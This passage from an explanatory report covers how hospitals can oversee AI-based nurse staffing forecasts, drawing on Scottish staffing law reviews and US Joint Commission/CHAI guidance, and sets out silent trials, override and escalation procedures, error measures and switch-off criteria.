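The second procedure deals with the current shift. A nurse who sees a staffing risk tells the person in charge, often the senior charge nurse. If that person can't solve the problem, they pass it to a more senior manager, who can pass it on as far as the board. Managers must take clinical advice if the decision is outside their expertise. The Scottish Government guidance says everyone who reported the risk, tried to reduce it or gave advice must be told the decision and the reasons. They can formally record their disagreement and ask for a review, unless members of the board made the decision. Boards should have a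 standard form for disagreements, and the guidance suggests that they review how many they receive and why.

Boards don't have to use a numerical tool for this daily assessment. Many are introducing SafeCare, a program that compares the staff on duty with patients' needs, but the law requires them to find and reduce risks whatever number a program produces.

### What the first official reviews found

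In the Scottish Government's *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019 2024/25 Ministerial Annual Report*, 14 of the 19 boards reported "reasonable" assurance that they were complying with the law overall, three "substantial" and two "limited". They were more confident about the common staffing method, for which 56 per cent reported substantial assurance.

Inspectors judged the boards' use of the method less favourably than the boards had in their own marks. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019* (2026), the regulator's review of the method, covers 12 inspection reports from seven boards. Inspectors found no examples of good practice in using the method and told every board to improve something. The contrast is striking, although these hospitals may not be typical, because at least two of the inspections were follow-ups to earlier ones.

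The main reason tool runs didn't comply with the rules was that nobody had completed the professional judgement assessment. Automation makes the tool's number even easier to produce, but a nurse still has to spend time on the judgement.

The regulator also interviewed staff from four boards. Some said the method had helped them get extra posts or use fewer agency staff. Others were disillusioned because senior leaders never reviewed their requests, or because the requests brought no more staff. Some had believed that completing the method would automatically bring more nurses.

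For daily escalation, many boards still relied on conversations and emails, which are hard to trace afterwards. Shortages also pulled clinical leaders away from supervision to look after patients. Reports to the regulator were often late. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019* (2025), an earlier annual report, shows that NHS Fife's report for April to June 2024 arrived on 9 October.

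The 2026 review couldn't easily establish whether the method had changed staffing, because the tools record data by roster, national workforce figures group wards by specialty, and quality is measured by ward. A hospital that introduces new software can avoid this problem by using the same ward codes in its rosters, forecasts and incident reports from the start.

The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a union and professional body that helped to shape the law, is more critical. Its *Evaluating the impact of the Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019* (2026) argues that the official reports show that procedures exist but not whether they help nurses. The levels of assurance that boards claim also seem inconsistent. NHS 24, the national telephone service, claimed substantial assurance that clinical leaders had time to lead, although it reported that vacancies and absences forced senior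 charge nurses to do clinical work. NHS Fife had some evidence that its leaders got this time, but claimed only reasonable assurance.

The RCN's best evidence comes from an independent survey of NHS nursing staff by the University of Pennsylvania and Edinburgh Napier University. Of those surveyed, 83 per cent said that staffing levels frequently or always depended on what was available or funded rather than on what patients needed. Only 26 per cent were frequently or always told the outcome of staffing decisions. The survey ran between May and July 2024, just after the law took effect, so it provides a baseline and can't show whether the law has worked. The RCN wants later surveys to measure any change, and better reporting of the data from tool runs. Boards don't currently publish the numbers of staff required and provided.

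### The American guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and technology companies, published guidance on AI on 17 September 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. It covers AI in health care generally, under seven headings that include governance, monitoring, safety reporting, bias and training.

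Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* summarises several recommendations that apply directly to staffing software: hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally, name the people responsible for monitoring it, and monitor riskier uses more closely. A table in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) also lists regular bias audits and reporting AI incidents through existing safety reporting systems. Nurses could then report a dangerously low forecast on the form they already use for a fall or a drug error.

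The American Organization for Nursing Leadership also drew its members' attention to local validation and monitoring, in a news item, *Joint Commission releases AI guidance*, rather than a policy of its own. The Joint Commission and CHAI call their guidance "initial" and "high-level", so a hospital still has to choose its own tests and limits.

### Before the software affects staffing

The hospital first needs to name an owner for the system, ideally a senior nurse who can switch the software off without asking the vendor or the finance department. The owner needs an analyst to help and a deputy at night. Scotland's guidance makes the organisation accountable rather than the individuals who carry out its procedures, which should stop the owner from becoming a scapegoat.

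The next step is to compare the software's estimates with observed care. If the software's error on a ward varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of five hours, observing 25 shifts would show the average error to within about two hours, which is enough to detect a 10 per cent undercount on a ward that needs 50 hours. Following five nurses through all 25 twelve-hour shifts would take 1,500 hours of observers' time. A single observer who walked around the ward every few minutes, noting what each nurse was doing and for whom, would need 300 hours, though the results for individual patients would be less precise. An experienced nurse should also judge what care patients needed but didn't get. Wards whose patients need the most care are a sensible place to start, because the prediction studies found the largest underestimates there.

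In a silent trial, the software forecasts the workload for every shift, but the people who set staffing don't see the forecasts and keep using their existing method. The hospital later compares both with an independent assessment of need. During the trial, the software's mistakes can't harm patients, and its forecasts can't influence the staffing or charting used to test them. The trial should also test each ward's past average as a forecast, since in Zurich it performed almost as well as the best model.

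A trial has to be long enough to include enough busy shifts to measure how often the software predicts them. If one shift in ten is unusually busy, three months of day and night shifts would give about 18 busy ones per ward. With so few, the estimated share of busy shifts that the software predicts would be uncertain by up to 23 percentage points either way. Combining eight wards would reduce this to about eight points, or somewhat more if the wards tend to be busy on the same days. But the combined figure could hide one ward where the software fails badly, so the owner should check each ward as well.

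The hospital must also decide how much protection against shortages it wants. If a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, it should staff to the 80th percentile of need, as calculated earlier. The chief nurse and the finance director should agree on this ratio in writing before anyone sees what the resulting staffing would cost. The software should then show the number of staff needed separately from the number the hospital can afford. If someone builds the budget limit into the recommendation, the records will no longer show shortages that still exist on the ward.

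A ward can be short of nurses even when the forecast of need is correct, if more staff are absent than planned. The RCN cites an inspection of a ward in NHS Highland where 18.9 per cent of staff time was lost to sickness, compared with the 4 per cent assumed in workforce planning. That ward would have about 15 per cent fewer nursing hours than planned.

### Approval, override and escalation

The charge nurse should enter her own estimate before seeing the forecast. Scotland's method similarly keeps nurses' judgement separate from the tool's figure until the board compares them. The radiography experiment gives some indirect support for entering the estimate first. The software could withhold its forecast until she has entered a number, which would prevent the omission that Scottish inspectors kept finding. But a nurse with no time to think will just type in yesterday's number, so the hospital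 also has to give her time to make the estimate.

If the senior nurse disagrees with the forecast, she should be able to change it and choose a short reason, such as "sicker than the chart shows", "more arrivals expected" or "nurse lacks the skill". Requiring a long explanation would discourage her from making changes. The hospital should keep override counts out of performance reviews and tell her what resulted from her changes. It could let her raise the staffing request alone but require a second senior nurse to agree to a reduction, since a shortage usually does more harm than a surplus.

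When staff override the system to request more nurses, the request has to reach someone who can provide them. The first call might go to a site manager who can move nurses or bring in temporary staff. If the manager can't find anyone within, say, 30 minutes, the request should go to an executive with the power to postpone operations or send new admissions elsewhere. Scotland's guidance lists all of these options, as well as accepting the risk. Whoever accepts the risk should have to sign the record, so that an unanswered request isn't treated as a decision to accept it.

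### One shift from forecast to review

In this invented example, the ward expects 20 patients for Wednesday's day shift and has five nurses on the roster, who together can provide 50 hours of care. The forecast workload averages 45 hours, with a standard deviation of five hours, so the 80th percentile is about 49 hours.

| Time | What happens | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3 pm | The software forecasts the need and recommends five nurses | Forecast, software version, time of the latest data, missing entries |
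| 3.05 pm | Before seeing this, the charge nurse estimates 56 hours because a confused patient needs almost constant watching | Her estimate and the time she entered it |
| 3.10 pm | She sees the forecast and asks for a sixth nurse | The override and her reason: "constant watching, not in chart" |
| 3.40 pm | The site manager finds a nurse for the first six hours, and an executive postpones one admission | Who decided, what they tried and the reasons |
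| Wednesday, 6.45 am | The program assigns the confused patient to a new graduate, and the charge nurse gives him to someone more experienced | Both assignments and the reason: "skill" |
| 7 pm | The nurses report one late round of observations | Missed or late care, and each nurse's workload |
| Thursday morning | A senior nurse who hasn't seen the forecast judges that the patients needed 54 hours | The assessed need, both errors and any action |

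The extra nurse added about five hours of care, bringing the total available to 55. The postponed admission would have taken an hour and a half, so without either change the ward would have needed 55.5 hours and had only 50. The charge nurse's estimate, after subtracting the postponed admission, was half an hour too high. The software's 80th percentile was five hours below what the ward needed even after the postponement.

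Need should exceed the 80th percentile on one shift in five, so one such shift doesn't prove that the software is faulty. But the owner can check whether the forecasts also left out other patients who needed constant watching. She should tell the charge nurse what she finds. If the problem keeps happening, it belongs in the ward's yearly staffing review, where Scottish boards must consider shortages reported during the year.

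### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts below required staffing | Share of shifts with fewer nursing hours than an independent assessment required | Using the software's own figure hides its underestimates |
| Forecast error | Forecast minus assessed need, as an average and as a typical size, for each ward and patient group | Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average |
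| Override rate and outcomes | Share of recommendations that staff changed, and how often their version was closer to the assessed need | Staff may accept bad recommendations |
| Missed care | Share of necessary tasks in a sample that nurses did late or not at all | Overworked nurses may not report them |
| Spread of workload | Share of shifts on which one nurse had more than ten hours of work while a colleague had at least two to spare | Predicted hours may miss the hardest patients |

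The hospital should at least compare errors by patients' language, disability, ethnicity and age. It also needs to compare nurses' workloads over several months.

The override rate is particularly easy to misread because it doesn't show how many bad recommendations got through. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations at each of two hospitals, and nurses at each change 50 of them, an override rate of 5 per cent. At the first hospital, 20 recommendations are bad. Nurses correct 18 of these and also change 32 good ones, so two bad recommendations get through. At the second, 200 are bad. Nurses correct 40 of these and also change 10 good ones, so 160 get through.

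To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to check a random sample of the recommendations that nurses accepted. In a sample of 100, the first hospital would probably find no bad ones, while the second would find about 17. Reviewing only overrides, or only shifts where a patient came to harm, would miss most of the bad recommendations accepted at the second hospital. A falling override rate is a good sign if reviewers also find fewer errors in the accepted recommendations. If they find more, the charge nurses may have stopped checking the recommendations, perhaps because nobody answered their requests.

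### Switching the software off

The hospital should stop the software immediately for some faults, such as a broken connection to the patient records or a forecast based on yesterday's patients. After an update, a new set of care levels or a change in the kind of patients on a ward, the hospital should return the software to a silent trial, at least on the wards affected. If a patient suffers serious harm and a forecast may have contributed, the hospital should suspend the software on that ward while it investigates.

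A hospital needs a numerical limit on shortages to detect gradual failures. A ward staffed to the 80th percentile should be short on about one day shift in five. Three shortages in a fortnight are therefore little evidence of a failure, because chance alone would produce three or more in over half of fortnights. Six or more would happen by chance in only about 4 per cent of fortnights, but in 79 per cent if the ward were really short on half its shifts. With 30 wards, a limit of six would still cause roughly one false alarm a fortnight, and more if busy days cluster. It is better to treat the alarm as a reason to check the forecasts within a day or two, and to switch the software off if they are consistently too low.

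When the software is off, the charge nurse can use the ward's usual staffing for that type of shift, a short paper form for rating patients and any legal minimum ratio. In Scotland, boards that lacked the digital system told ministers they managed staffing risks through written procedures and safety huddles, which are short meetings where senior staff compare wards. This suggests a hospital can cope without software, though the boards were reporting on themselves. Staff should practise the manual method about once a month, because new charge nurses may never have used it. They also need to keep a paper log, because decisions made during a failure will otherwise be as hard to trace as the concerns escalated verbally in Scotland.

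### What supervision costs

Suppose a hospital has 30 wards with two shifts a day, and a charge nurse on each ward spends ten minutes checking the forecast for each shift. That takes ten hours a day. Reviewing six overrides and four accepted recommendations the next day, at ten minutes each, takes another hour and 40 minutes. Over a year, the total equals between two and three full-time posts.

Rating patients by hand three times a day, as many English wards do, takes about half an hour per ward, or 15 hours a day across the same hospital. Properly supervised software would therefore save a little over three hours a day, plus some data entry. The hospital would save all 15 hours only if it went without supervision. More accurate forecasts would be a better reason to buy the software, if the silent trial shows that it produces them.

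Charge nurses will differ in how they override the system. One might ask for a sixth nurse whenever the ward feels busy, while another almost never asks. Some may favour their friends when they change assignments. Giving several charge nurses the same written cases would show how much their decisions differ, and discussing the differences could help them agree on when to ask for more staff. The hospital shouldn't expect complete agreement, because part of the value of an override comes from what an individual nurse knows about her patients.

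Supervision is hardest when a hospital has no spare nurses, because even a correct override may bring no help. Postponing operations would reduce the work on a surgical ward but do little for a medical ward full of emergency patients. The hospital should therefore count how many requests for help lead to an extra nurse or less work. If only ten in every 100 do, most of the charge nurses' requests record a shortage without relieving it.

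Those documents could still help when the hospital sets next year's budget, as they did for the Scottish staff who won extra posts. They would be harder to ignore if the hospital published how many nurses each ward needed and how many it had.
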